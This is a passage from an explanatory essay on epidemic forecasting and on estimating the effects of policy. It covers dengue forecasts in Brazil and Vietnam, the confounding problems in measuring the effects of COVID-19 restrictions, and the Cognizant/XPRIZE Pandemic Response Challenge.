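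No model was consistently best. *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control* reports that performance varied between years and places, especially in 2024, when the weather and the epidemic were far from normal. The organizers therefore combined the models, and Brazil's health authorities adopted the combined forecasts for planning.

A team at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) used temperature, rainfall and drought indicators to forecast dengue in Brazil. BSC's *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks* describes the team's model as among the best during the 2024 epidemic, particularly at following an outbreak that departed from the usual seasonal pattern. Climate data ought to help in such a year, when the usual pattern is a poor guide. But this is the team's assessment of its own model, and a ranking doesn't show how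 the model would have performed without climate data.

Fifteen teams entered 19 models in the second round. *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025* (Coelho, 2025) lists the 15 models that the organizers kept: five neural-network or other machine-learning models, four Bayesian statistical models, three autoregressive models and three based on how the disease spreads. The organizers excluded three others for methodological problems and one because it came without a forecast for the coming season.

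The teams forecast weekly cases by state from week 41, in early October, to week 40 of the following year, but could use data only up to week 25, in June. The forecasts therefore covered weeks 16 to 67 after the last data. In the endemic–epidemic example, 300 current cases add only 8 cases to a forecast 16 weeks ahead. The teams first forecast three past seasons under this rule, then the upcoming 2025–26 season. The tests on past seasons relied on the teams not using later data, but for 2025–26 no later data existed, so no model could benefit from knowing the weather in advance.

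To compare seasons and states of different sizes, the organizers divided the sum of the weekly WIS values by the total number of cases. They then took the median of the forecasts from the five models that scored best in the first two test seasons. In the third season, which they had not used to choose the models, this combination was 12% more accurate on average than the best single model, and more consistent from state to state. *Ensemble approaches for short-term dengue fever forecasts* (2025) also combines statistical, machine-learning and transmission models, forecasting one to three months ahead in more than 180 places around the world.

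For 2025–26, Coelho reported a forecast of 1.8 million probable cases in Brazil, with 65–70% of them in the southeast. This was probably too high. The Pan American Health Organization's *Report on the epidemiological situation of dengue in endemic countries* (2026) records 1,373,756 suspected cases across the Americas in the first 26 weeks of 2026, 61% fewer than a year earlier. That period normally includes Brazil's peak. Even if all of those cases had been in Brazil, the country would have needed over 400,000 more in the quiet months before and after to reach the forecast.

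### Supplies and mosquito control months ahead

Dengue cases in Brazil usually rise sharply after January and peak around April. The organizers presented their 2025 forecasts to the health ministry on 31 October, about five months before the usual peak. That is enough time to order test kits and intravenous fluids, train staff and start mosquito control. A forecast made in March would be far more accurate but too late for most of these preparations. It would still help hospitals arrange staff and triage units for the following weeks.

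Forecasts at this range are very uncertain. In Mexico, Johansson, Reich and colleagues found that three or more months ahead, the 95% intervals for the peak months generally ran from almost no cases to more than the country had ever recorded. They judged such forecasts to be of little use to health services beyond one month. In Rio, the 95% intervals 12 weeks ahead were on average 1,400 to 2,100 cases wide, depending on the model, and the outcome still fell outside them more than an eighth of the time.

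*A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases* describes a model that forecasts dengue in 118 Brazilian health districts 52 weeks ahead, using only past case counts. The model sorts the possible totals into four bands, from typical to exceptionally high, which show the uncertainty in a form planners can use. For 2022–23, it gave a 25% chance of more than 1,405,191 cases, and 1,436,034 occurred. The next season had 6,454,020 cases, about four and a half times as many.

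Even a forecast this vague can decide some purchases. Suppose a ministry had enough stock for 1.4 million cases in 2022. The forecast gave a one-in-four chance of cases exceeding that number, so extra stock was worth buying if a shortage would cost more than four times as much as the stock. Test kits that keep for two seasons are a safer purchase than kits that expire after one season, because the ministry can use any left over the following season. Hiring hundreds of temporary nurses for April would be much harder to justify on the same forecast.

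The forecasts can also help a ministry decide where to act first. *Evaluating probabilistic dengue risk forecasts from a prototype early warning system* examines forecasts for the 2014 football World Cup in Brazil, published three months before the tournament. They identified 57% of the areas that turned out to have high dengue risk in June, compared with 33% for seasonal averages. Mosquito control guided by the forecasts would have reached more of the high-risk areas, but would still have missed 43% of them.

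When forecasts arrive every month, an official can also wait for the next one. Vietnam has had such a system, D-MOSS, in all 63 provinces since June 2019. *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* (Campbell, Colón-González and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its live forecasts. In four decision scenarios, the system correctly predicted whether cases would pass an outbreak threshold up to 83–94% of the time, depending on the scenario and on how probable an outbreak had to be to trigger a warning. High accuracy is easy to achieve when outbreaks are rare, because never predicting one would be correct in most months. An unusually early outbreak in June 2022 was hard to forecast. Whether it was better to wait another month varied from case to case, presumably because waiting reduces false alarms but leaves less time to act.

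Weather data have another advantage where case reports are poor. Benedum, Shea and colleagues (2020), in *Weekly dengue forecasts in Iquitos, Peru; San Juan, Puerto Rico; and Singapore*, compared the value of case counts and weather because many countries lack good surveillance. A district without reliable counts can't use an autoregressive model, and weather may be its only current information. It still needs some record of past cases, its own or a similar district's, to learn how cases respond to weather.

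The ministry can buy supplies using only a forecast, but to decide on mosquito control it also has to know how much spraying reduces cases. In the endemic–epidemic example with a multiplier of 1.1, 300 cases grow to 1,369 in 12 weeks. If spraying lowered the multiplier to 1.05, there would be 857 cases, and at 0.95 there would be 346. A seasonal forecast can show that a district is likely to face 1,369 cases without spraying, but the ministry has to learn from trials or past campaigns whether spraying would reduce that to 857 or 346.

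## Estimating what COVID-19 restrictions did

A ministry can run a trial to learn how spraying affects dengue. In spring 2020, governments closed schools, shops and borders without trials, so the effects have to be estimated from records of what each government did and how many people then fell ill. Roy and colleagues propose fitting static models to this kind of record and using the weight on each decision to estimate its effect. Governments made thousands of decisions about COVID-19 within a few months, but a straightforward fit can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

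### Why restrictions seem to raise cases

Suppose a region starts with 20 cases a week. Cases grow by half each week, except in weeks with a restriction, when they fall by a fifth. The government imposes the restriction in any week with more than 100 cases and lifts it otherwise.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 | 30 | 45 | 68 | 101 | 81 | 122 | 97 | 146 | 117 | 93 | 140 |
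| Restriction | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Growth to next week | ×1.5 | ×1.5 | ×1.5 | ×1.5 | ×0.8 | ×1.5 | ×0.8 | ×1.5 | ×0.8 | ×0.8 | ×1.5 | ×0.8 |

The five restricted weeks average 125 cases and the other seven average 62. A static regression of cases on the restriction therefore gives

$$\text{cases} = 62 + 63\,D$$

where *D* is 1 in a restricted week and 0 otherwise. An analyst who took the 63 as an effect would tell the government that its restriction had added 63 cases a week. Without any restriction, the region would have had 1,730 cases in week 12 instead of 140.

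The arithmetic of the regression is correct, but high cases cause the restriction, so the restriction is a sign of high cases. This is *reverse causation*, in which the outcome influences the decision that is supposed to explain it. The equation is still useful for prediction, since someone who knew only that the region was under restrictions could infer that it had a lot of cases. More weeks of data or a more flexible method, such as gradient boosting, would only estimate the same misleading difference more precisely.

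*Data-Driven and Machine-Learning Methods to Project Coronavirus Disease 2019 Pandemic Trend* compares government responses in six countries of the eastern Mediterranean region. Iran had the lowest average strictness score of the six, but around November 2020 its score became the highest, and it also had the most confirmed cases. A regression across countries that month would have linked strict rules with large epidemics.

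Using weekly growth as the outcome, as in the bottom row of the table, avoids this problem. Cases multiply by 1.5 in every week without a restriction and by 0.8 in every week with one, so a regression of weekly growth on restrictions recovers the true effect, a 47% cut in the growth factor (0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53). *COVID-19 case doubling time associated with non-pharmaceutical interventions and vaccination* uses a similar outcome, the time cases take to double, in 137 countries. In countries with highly effective governments, each day of full workplace closure was associated with a doubling time about 2% longer, compared with a little over 1% longer in other countries.

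Growth can be used as the outcome here because the hypothetical government reacts only to the number of cases. If the government instead waited for unusually fast growth before acting, the same problem would return, because restrictions would coincide with whatever else was speeding up the epidemic.

### The reproduction number

Most studies of restrictions measure growth by the reproduction number, the *R*<sub>t</sub> of the renewal equation, which is the number of people a typical infected person infects. When *R*<sub>t</sub> is 2, each round of infections is twice as large as the one before. When it is 1, the epidemic holds steady, and when it is below 1, the epidemic shrinks. The *basic* reproduction number, *R*<sub>0</sub>, is the value of *R*<sub>t</sub> at the start, before anyone has immunity or has changed their behavior.

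*R* counts growth per round of infection, so converting it to weekly growth requires the time between one infection and the next. For COVID-19 in early 2020 this was about five days. If every infection took exactly that long, the weekly growth factors in the table would correspond to

$$R = 1.5^{5/7} \approx 1.34 \quad\text{and}\quad R = 0.8^{5/7} \approx 0.85$$

The restriction lowers *R* by 36% and weekly growth by 47%, so percentages from two studies are comparable only if both refer to the same quantity.

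An estimate of *R* also depends on when infections happened, which nobody observes directly. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) starts from an average of about 11 days between infection and a confirmed test, and about 22 days between infection and death.

Ignoring the delay between infection and reporting makes a restriction's effect look smaller. Suppose clinics in the invented region report every case one week after infection, and the government acts on the reports. Reported cases then multiply by 1.08 in an average restricted week and by 1.38 in an average unrestricted one, so the restriction seems to cut growth by 22% instead of 47%. In the first week of each restriction, the reports still show infections from before it began. An analyst who knows the delay can correct for this by matching each week's growth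 in reports with the restriction in force a week earlier. Real delays vary from patient to patient, so researchers have to spread each case or death over a range of possible infection dates, which makes the timing less certain.

Timing matters most when several measures are introduced together. If the region closed its schools and banned gatherings on the same day every time, the data would show only their joint effect, which multiplied the growth factor by 0.53. The data would fit equally well if the school closure had the whole effect, if the ban did, or if each multiplied the growth factor by 0.73. Separating the two effects requires a place or period with only one of the measures, but in March 2020 many European governments introduced all their measures within a couple of weeks.

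### Four methods on one list of measures

Haug, Geyrhofer and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the measures with a very detailed list. It holds 6,068 measures that 79 territories (countries and US states) introduced in March and April 2020, from lockdowns to disinfecting shared surfaces. The team estimated *R* from confirmed cases and related it to the measures in four ways:

- A case-control analysis compared territories that had adopted a measure with similar ones that had not.
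- A regression with the same penalty as ARGO set the weight of a measure to zero unless it clearly improved the fit.
- A random forest predicted *R* from the measures, and the team ranked each measure by how much the predictions depended on it.
- A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, learned from the sequence of measures in each territory. The team then deleted one measure at a time from every sequence and recomputed *R*.

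The table gives the estimated change in *R* for some of the measures. It omits the random forest, whose ranking does not show whether a measure raised or lowered *R*. The score is the average of all four methods' results, each rescaled from 0 for the least effective measure to 100% for the most effective. A score of 83% therefore does not mean that a measure cut *R* by 83%.

| Measure | Case-control | Penalized regression | Transformer | Score |
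|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canceling small gatherings | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.33 | 83% |
| Closing schools and universities | −0.16 | −0.21 | −0.15 | 73% |
| Border restrictions | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 56% |
| Canceling mass gatherings | −0.33 | 0 | −0.13 | 53% |
| Aid to vulnerable people | −0.17 | −0.18 | +0.09 | 41% |
| National lockdown | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.01 | 25% |

Of the 46 categories with enough examples to analyze, six had a significant effect in all four methods, including the top three in the table and national lockdown. The methods agreed much less on the size of the effects. For mass gatherings, the case-control estimate is one of the largest, while the penalized regression gives exactly zero. Countries typically banned mass gatherings shortly before small ones, and a penalized regression tends to assign the whole effect to one of two overlapping measures. Haug and colleagues similarly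 attribute the low score for lockdowns to the measures that countries already had in place, which left little for a lockdown to add.

The agreement among the four methods is less impressive than it seems, because they all used the same cases and dates. Johns Hopkins' *Ranking the effectiveness of worldwide COVID-19 government interventions*, a short review of the study, notes that the methods relied on similar assumptions and were all subject to biases. If people had begun to stay home before the rules required it, each method would have counted that as an effect of the rules. Haug and colleagues also repeated the analysis on two other databases with 42,151 measures. This guards against errors in one team's coding, but those databases cover the same governments in the same weeks.

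Some of the results clearly reflect how infections were measured. For example, expanding laboratory testing appeared to raise *R*, presumably because more tests found more of the existing infections.

### Deaths traced back to infections

Flaxman and colleagues (2020), a team at Imperial College London, used deaths instead of cases because testing changed from week to week in early 2020, while countries recorded deaths more consistently. The study covered 11 European countries up to 4 May 2020 and five measures: isolating when ill, encouraging social distancing, banning public events, closing schools, and lockdown.

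The team later published its method as software, which Scott, Gandy and colleagues (2021), in *epidemia*, describe. Two equations connect the reproduction number to the number of deaths:

$$i_t = R_t \sum_{s<t} i_s\, g_{t-s}, \qquad y_t = a \sum_{s<t} i_s\, \pi_{t-s}$$

The first equation is the renewal equation, where *i* is the number of infections and *g* gives the weights on past infections. In the second equation, *y*<sub>t</sub> is the expected number of deaths on day *t*, *a* is the share of infections that are fatal, and π gives the probability of each possible delay from infection to death. If 1% of infections are fatal and death always comes three weeks later, 50 deaths this week imply 5,000 infections three weeks ago. A series of deaths therefore gives a series of infections, which can be used to calculate *R*.

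A third equation brings in the decisions:

$$R_t = R_0 \exp\big(-\alpha_1 I_{1,t} - \dots - \alpha_K I_{K,t} - \beta I^*_t\big)$$

Each *I* is 1 while a measure is in force and 0 otherwise, and the corresponding α, which is the same in every country, sets how strongly that measure lowers *R*. The last term adds an extra effect for the final measure that a country introduced, with a separate β for each country. Unlike a regression of cases on restrictions, this model avoids the simplest form of reverse causation, because the measures act on transmission and the renewal equation determines the number of infections.

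*R* fell below 1 in all 11 countries. *The coronavirus response*, a later critique, quotes the two results that drew the most attention: lockdown had cut transmission by 81% (interval 75% to 87%), and the measures together had averted 3.1 million deaths. The figure for deaths averted compares recorded deaths with a scenario in which *R* stayed at its starting value. That scenario assumes nobody would have changed their behavior without government action, even as hospitals filled up.

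Soltesz and colleagues (2020) reran the published code and concluded that the data could not support the result for lockdown. Their main evidence is Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. The model estimated that Sweden's last measure, a ban on public events, reduced *R* by 71%, while the same type of ban reduced *R* by less than 2% in the other ten countries, where a lockdown came later. A ban on events is very unlikely to work so well only in Sweden. When the critics changed which Swedish measure counted as the last, the large effect moved to the new last measure. The change was realistic because the choice depends on questions such as whether a ban on gatherings of 500 people counts as a ban on public events, or only the later ban on gatherings of 50.

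The country-specific β allows the model to fit the fall in deaths in Sweden, which had no lockdown. Measures came so close together, and deaths followed infections by such a variable delay, that the data gave little information on which measures worked. Critics have also objected that *R* could change only on the dates of government measures, so the model had to represent any gradual decline as a sudden drop on one of those dates.

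The Imperial team acknowledged part of this from the start. Its paper states that the measures came too close together to identify the individual effects of any except lockdown, and Scott and colleagues repeat that the effects of measures applied in sequence can be hard to separate. In 2025 Flaxman, two of his original co-authors and two colleagues answered a related criticism of the model's sudden drops in transmission. They conceded that assuming abrupt changes is flawed, but argued that assuming perfectly smooth ones is too, and that the truth is probably in between. This is a fair defense of the general approach, but it does not restore the claim that lockdown in particular caused most of the reduction in transmission.

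### Forty-one countries and 206 checks

Brauner and colleagues built on the Imperial model and tried to fix its weaknesses. They used both cases and deaths, let the effect of each measure vary somewhat from country to country, and dropped the special term for the last measure. Most importantly, their data varied more, covering 41 countries from 22 January to 30 May 2020. The average pair of measures had 504 country-days on which one was in force without the other. Two of the authors separately looked up the date of every measure, because public databases often had the wrong dates.

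The effects multiply, as in the Imperial model. The table shows the estimated reduction in *R* with its 95% interval, which covers the variation between countries. The last column gives the share of 206 alternative analyses in which the effect stayed in the same class: small (under 17.5%), moderate (up to 35%) or large. In these analyses the team left out countries, changed the assumed delays, used only cases or only deaths, or altered the model's structure.

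| Measure | Reduction in *R* | Most common class in 206 analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% (0 to 40%) | moderate, 81% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% (12 to 52%) | moderate, 66% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% (17 to 60%) | large, 99% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% (−8 to 40%) | moderate, 58% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% (−3 to 49%) | moderate, 98% |
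| Schools and universities closed | 38% (16 to 54%) | large, 96% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of the rest | 13% (−5 to 31%) | small, 96% |

The average *R*<sub>0</sub> was 3.3. Closing schools and universities, closing high-risk businesses and limiting gatherings to 10 people would together reduce the reproduction number to roughly 3.3 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.58 ≈ 0.97, which is just below 1, without a stay-at-home order.

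The 13% for stay-at-home orders and the Imperial study's 81% for lockdown measure different things. Countries that ordered people to stay home had nearly always closed schools and businesses and banned gatherings already, or did so at the same time. Brauner and colleagues estimated only the additional effect of the order, while the Imperial study's "lockdown" figure included the effects of several of these measures. All the measures in the newer study together reduced *R* by 77%, so the two studies agree reasonably well on the combined effect, though they disagree on how much individual measures contributed.

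The 206 analyses are good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one arbitrary modeling choice, but weaker evidence that it reflects causal effects, because they all use the same historical data. Brauner and colleagues tested for unobserved influences by leaving measures out of the model one at a time and by adding others from a different database. The results held up, though the researchers note that such tests cannot provide certainty. They could not separate the effects of closing schools and closing universities, because most countries closed both within days of each other. They also could not tell whether closing schools worked by keeping students apart or by alarming their parents. They ended each country's record when it first lifted a measure, so the estimates do not show the effect of reopening.

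Later researchers have made more modest claims about individual measures. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, estimate the effect of whole sets of measures over time. They say results over long periods are hard to interpret for reasons that include interactions between measures, growing immunity, new variants and the seasons.

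### Caution before the order

People who read about full hospitals may cancel dinners and stop taking the bus before the law requires it. This voluntary caution is a confounder because rising cases prompt both it and the restrictions, and it lowers transmission in the same weeks. In the invented region, suppose people become careful whenever cases exceed 100, which lowers weekly growth from 1.5 to 1.1, and the restriction lowers it further to 0.8. The regression of growth on restrictions still gives a cut of 47%, but the restriction itself cuts growth by only 27% (0.8 / 1.1 = 0.73).

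One study tried to subtract this effect by comparing eight countries with Sweden and South Korea, which had no mandatory stay-at-home orders or business closures. According to its summary, quoted in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), case growth fell significantly in nine of the ten countries, including Sweden and South Korea, and stricter measures had no clear additional benefit in any country. This supports the idea that voluntary behavior and milder rules did a lot to slow the spread. But the comparison assumes that, say, Italy without a lockdown would have followed the course of Sweden or South Korea. Also, a benefit that is not statistically clear in 16 comparisons of noisy case counts may still be substantial.

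In the fullest recent reassessment, *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) argue that lockdowns did not necessarily cause the fall in cases that followed them in country after country. They reason that governments impose a lockdown only as a last resort while cases are still rising, and that every wave ends eventually, so cases would rise until the lockdown and then fall whether or not lockdowns worked. Reported cases and deaths also trail infections, so rising deaths just before a lockdown do not show that earlier measures had failed.

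Wood and colleagues then reconstructed when the fatal infections happened. Their equation for deaths resembles the Imperial one, but infections follow a smooth curve that can bend at any time, without a renewal equation or a list of measures. Across ten European countries, infections began to fall at the moment of lockdown in only two cases, the first Belgian lockdown and the second Italian one. In the other waves, infections peaked before the lockdown or began to fall without one. When the team replaced the Imperial model's sudden steps in *R* with a smooth curve for England, that model also put the peak in infections before the lockdown.

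The choice of a smooth curve also matters. In the discussion published with the paper, Flaxman and his colleagues simulated infections that stopped abruptly on day 200, and Wood's code placed the peak on day 195. Smoothing had moved the peak five days earlier, enough to make a lockdown that worked at once look as if it came after infections had already peaked. However, a survey that asked English people with antibodies when their symptoms had started also pointed to a peak before the first lockdown, and this evidence depends much less on the smoothing. It seems likely that a large part of the fall in *R* in England came before the stay-at-home order.

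This does not show that the order was unnecessary. Selby, another contributor to the discussion, notes that in Wood's reconstruction *R* reached 1 only just before the lockdown of 23 March 2020. He estimates that if *R* had stayed at about 1, the first wave would have killed around 100,000 people instead of 35,000. He also estimates, from how fast deaths fell afterwards, that *R* was about 0.83 under lockdown. If contacts had been 10% higher, *R* would have been 0.91 and the total number of later infections would have roughly doubled. Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns probably made waves subside faster.

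The lockdown may also have caused some of the caution that came before it. A week before the order, the prime minister told people to stop non-essential contact, and many probably expected a legal ban. Tildesley, an epidemic modeler, adds that people might have relaxed if the government had announced that no lockdown was needed. An estimate that counts only changes after the legal date leaves out any such effect, while one that attributes the whole fall in *R* to the government includes caution that would have happened anyway.

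Mobile-phone data on travel help to show when people began staying home, but not why, because a phone that stays at home may belong to someone obeying the law or someone afraid of the virus. Adding mobility to a regression can even make the estimate of a restriction's effect worse. A stay-at-home order works by reducing movement, so comparing weeks with the same amount of movement removes most of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

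### Why an accurate forecast can hide the effect

A dynamic model doesn't necessarily avoid these difficulties, because it can forecast well without capturing what drives the epidemic. In the invented region, a decision tree perfectly forecasts each week's cases from the previous week's alone, with no information about restrictions. It multiplies the previous week's cases by 0.8 if they exceed 100 and by 1.5 otherwise.

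The same tree would be just as accurate in a second region where the restriction does nothing and people voluntarily stay home whenever cases exceed 100. The two regions have identical case counts and restrictions in all 12 weeks. If both governments dropped their restrictions, cases would grow by half each week in the first region but follow the same course as before in the second. A forecaster can leave out the restriction because past cases already indicate when it applies, but the forecast does not show what would happen if the government changed its rule.

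*Dynamic causal modelling of mitigated epidemiological outcomes* (Friston, Flandin and Razi, 2020) describes a much more elaborate model with this property. Friston and colleagues fitted it to ten kinds of UK data, including deaths, surveys and travel, and made social distancing respond to the level of infection. They estimated that *R* had already fallen below 1 when the government announced a second national lockdown in autumn 2020. That fits the reconstruction by Wood and colleagues, but the model cannot separate distancing caused by orders from distancing caused by fear, because it treats both as a single response to infection.

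Adding past cases to a static regression does help. In the first region, a regression of next week's cases on this week's restriction alone gives an effect of +7 cases. With this week's cases as a second input, the fitted equation is

$$\text{cases next week} = 8 + 1.37 \times \text{cases this week} - 79\,D$$

The estimate now has the right sign, and 79 is not far from the true average of 88 cases prevented in the following week. The regression compares the restricted weeks with what we would expect from the case count alone.

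But restrictions were in place in every week with more than 100 cases and in no week with fewer. The data therefore contain no similar weeks with different decisions, so the regression extends the line from the quiet weeks into the busy ones and assumes that only the restriction changes at 100. In the second region, it would produce the same −79 even if the restriction did nothing. Governments also act on information missing from the case counts, such as a warning from hospitals, and adjusting for past cases cannot correct for that.

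The −79 also covers only one week. A restriction lowers next week's cases, which lowers the cases of the week after, and so on. Starting from 100 cases, the first region would have 41 cases after four weeks with the restriction and 506 after four weeks without it. An analyst who holds last week's cases fixed will miss most of this benefit unless she runs the equation forward.

### Staggered and randomized introduction

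Better evidence comes from similar places that faced the same epidemic and acted at different times. Suppose two towns have cases growing by half each week, and news of full hospitals makes people in both towns careful. The first town also imposes a restriction, while the second waits. Growth falls from 1.5 to 0.8 in the first and from 1.5 to 1.1 in the second. If *g* is the logarithm of weekly growth, the effect of the restriction is

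$$(g_{1,\text{after}} - g_{1,\text{before}}) - (g_{2,\text{after}} - g_{2,\text{before}}) = -0.63 - (-0.31) = -0.32$$

Converting back from logarithms gives 0.73, so the restriction itself cut growth by an estimated 27%. Subtracting the second town's change removes the effect of voluntary caution common to both towns. The comparison works only if growth in the two towns would have followed the same course without the restriction. That is more plausible if their growth was similar in the weeks before, and least plausible if the first town acted early because its doctors expected a worse outbreak.

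Choosing at random which towns restrict first removes this last worry. A ministry that plans to restrict 40 towns could pick 20 at random to start now and let the other 20 start two weeks later. If each town started with 100 cases and the growth rates were the same as above, the restricted towns would each have 64 cases after two weeks and the waiting towns 121. Chance would spread fearful and relaxed towns across both groups, so the difference in cases would estimate the effect of the restriction. Every town would still get the restriction, which makes the design easier to defend than one that withholds it from some towns altogether.

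In such a trial, most infections from those two weeks would reach the case counts only after the waiting towns had started their own restriction, so the ministry would have to count cases by estimated date of infection. People also travel between towns, which shrinks the difference between the groups, and residents of the waiting towns may become more careful because they know a restriction is coming. The precision depends far more on the number of towns than on the number of residents, because everyone in a town shares its outbreak. The lots have to be ready before the wave arrives, because a government that sees one region in trouble will want to restrict it first.

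## Models built to compare policies before acting

An official who has to decide this week cannot wait for a randomized trial. She can put the best available estimate of a restriction's effect into a dynamic model and run the epidemic forward under each choice. In the invented region, cases grow by half in a week without the restriction and fall by a fifth in a week with it. Starting from 100 cases, the next six weeks look like this:

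| Schedule | Weeks of restriction | Cases over six weeks | Cases in week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 3,117 | 1,139 |
| Last two weeks | 2 | 1,948 | 324 |
| First two weeks | 2 | 924 | 324 |
| Every other week, starting now | 3 | 728 | 173 |
| First three weeks | 3 | 560 | 173 |
| All six weeks | 6 | 295 | 26 |

Restricting early and restricting late lead to the same number of cases in week 6, but more than twice as many people fall ill by then if the restriction comes late. The table's accuracy depends on the two growth factors being correct and holding under schedules the region has never tried.

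### A recurrent network with restrictions as an input

Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, estimated the growth factors from data. The team, mostly at the technology company Cognizant, trained a recurrent neural network on daily COVID-19 cases and on Oxford University's record of eight kinds of restriction. Oxford codes each one from 0 (no measure) up to 2, 3 or 4. The model is

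$$z_n = \frac{P - y_{n-1}}{P}\,R_n\,z_{n-1}, \qquad R_n = \big(1 - g(A_n)\big)\,h(r_n)$$

Here *z*<sub>n</sub> is the average number of new cases over the week ending on day *n*, *P* is the population, and *y*<sub>n−1</sub> is the number of people who have had a recorded infection. The fraction slows the modeled epidemic as people become immune. *R*<sub>n</sub> is the growth factor from one day to the next, not the reproduction number. The function *h* predicts it from the growth factors of the previous 21 days, and *g* is the proportion by which restrictions over those days reduce that prediction. If *h* is 1.05 and *g* is 0.1, the daily growth factor is 0.945, and cases fall by about 33% a week. Without restrictions, they would rise by about 41% a week.

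To predict further ahead, the program uses each day's predicted growth as an input for later predictions, along with the schedule of restrictions the user wants to test. In the first section's terms, this is an iterated forecast from a lag regression with a decision *D* among its inputs.

Miikkulainen and colleagues forced all but one of the trainable weights in *g* to be positive or zero, so a stricter measure can never make the predicted epidemic worse. This builds the direction of the effect into the model, but the estimated size can still be wrong. The network's inputs are growth rates, not the number of cases, so it cannot directly represent people who stay home because hospitals are full. It would probably attribute much of the effect of their caution to the restrictions in force at the time.

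The team trained the model on data up to 6 May 2020 and tested it on the next 14 days in the 20 countries with the most cases.

| Method | Average error in next day's growth factor | Average error in the 14-day case total |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.510 | 42% |
| Random forest | 0.512 | 95% |
| Support vector regression | 0.520 | 71% |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.769 | 247% |
| Linear regression | 0.902 | 64% |

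The random forest was as accurate as the recurrent network one day ahead, but its error was more than twice as large over two weeks. Linear regression was the worst one day ahead and second best over two weeks. A model for comparing policies has to run for months, so next-day accuracy is a poor guide for choosing one. The test did not include a persistence baseline. An average error of 42% over two weeks is also large for a model that the team then ran for 180 days.

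### Searching for good schedules

Eight restrictions with several levels each, reset every day, allow far too many schedules to try one by one. Miikkulainen and colleagues therefore built a second, smaller network, the *prescriptor*. It takes the last 21 days of case growth and returns a level for each restriction. Nobody knows the right answers, so the team could not train it on examples. It used an evolutionary search, which works as follows:

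1. The program creates 250 prescriptors with random weights.
2. Each prescriptor sets the restrictions day by day for 180 days in 20 countries, while the first network predicts the cases.
3. The program scores each one on two counts, the average number of cases and the average sum of the restriction levels, which stands in for economic cost.
4. It keeps the best 6%, fills the other places by mixing the weights of good prescriptors and changing some at random, and starts again.

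After 110 rounds, which took about three days on one computer, the search returned a *Pareto front*, the set of options that no other option beats on one count without doing worse on the other. In the table of six schedules, restricting in the last two weeks is not on the front, because restricting in the first two takes just as many weeks and leads to fewer cases. The every-other-week schedule is not on it either. The remaining four are all reasonable choices, and the best one depends on how the official weighs a week of restriction against additional cases.

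The prescriptors in the middle of the front tended to lift most measures but keep restrictions on schools and workplaces. Some alternated, opening workplaces one week and partly closing them the next. Part of this pattern may come from the way the search calculates cost. Limiting gatherings to ten people is level 4 on Oxford's scale, and closing all but essential workplaces is level 3, so the search assigns a higher cost to the limit on gatherings, even though closing workplaces would probably do more economic damage.

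### The Pandemic Response Challenge

Cognizant and XPRIZE, an organization that runs prize competitions, turned this design into a public contest with a $500,000 prize. Meyerson, Francon and colleagues report in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (2024) that 102 teams from 23 countries took part. The contest covered 12 kinds of measure, now including masks, testing and contact tracing, across 235 countries, states and regions.

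XPRIZE's *Challenge Guidelines* (2020) set out two phases. In the first, teams submitted predictors by 22 December 2020 and could not change them afterwards. For three weeks the organizers compared the predictions with new cases and ranked the teams in each region by their total error per 100,000 people. Up to 50 teams went on to the second phase and submitted prescriptors, each of which could offer up to ten sets of schedules, from strict to lenient. The rules also let the burden of each measure differ between regions, since closing public transport is a bigger sacrifice in London than in Los Angeles.

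No government was going to carry out dozens of rival plans, so the organizers scored the prescriptors in simulation. A standard predictor estimated the cases under each plan for up to 90 days, and a prescriptor earned a point for every rival it beat on both cases and cost. A second score measured how much each entry contributed to new prescriptors evolved from the submissions. Cognizant's *Phase 2* describes how the organizers trained neural networks to imitate all 169 submitted prescriptors, evolved the copies together for 100 generations, and traced the ancestry of the results. One team supplied 21% of the ancestry on average, and eight of the 22 teams supplied less than 1% each. Judges combined both scores with their view of how usable and well explained each entry was.

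The live test in the first phase tested forecasting fairly, but it was weak evidence that a predictor had estimated the effects of restrictions accurately, because a model can forecast three weeks of cases well from past cases alone. The second phase depended on those estimates. If the standard predictor overstated the effect of closing schools, the teams that proposed closing the most schools would have scored well for it.

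Searching makes this problem worse, because a better search more reliably finds the measures whose benefits the predictor overestimates. Suppose three measures cost the same and each actually multiplies weekly cases by 0.8, but the predictor's estimates are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Although these errors average zero, a search will always pick the measure estimated at 0.7. The forecast will then be that 100 weekly cases will fall to 24 in four weeks, when they will actually fall to 41.

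Meyerson and colleagues later continued the evolution from the 169 copies. The new prescriptors improved on about 75% of the copies' front, and by one measure decision-makers with a fixed tolerance for restrictions would nearly always choose one of the new prescriptors. The comparison is good evidence that combining the teams' ideas works better than starting from random networks. But the same predictor guided the search and scored the results, so the comparison is little evidence of how many infections any of the plans would prevent.

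XPRIZE reports that one of the two winning teams, from Valencia, helped the Valencian government predict and respond to a major surge. The effect of the team's advice cannot be determined from one region without a comparison. According to *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (2023), the contest also led to Project Resilience, an effort hosted by a United Nations agency to build similar tools for other problems.

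### Scenarios from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

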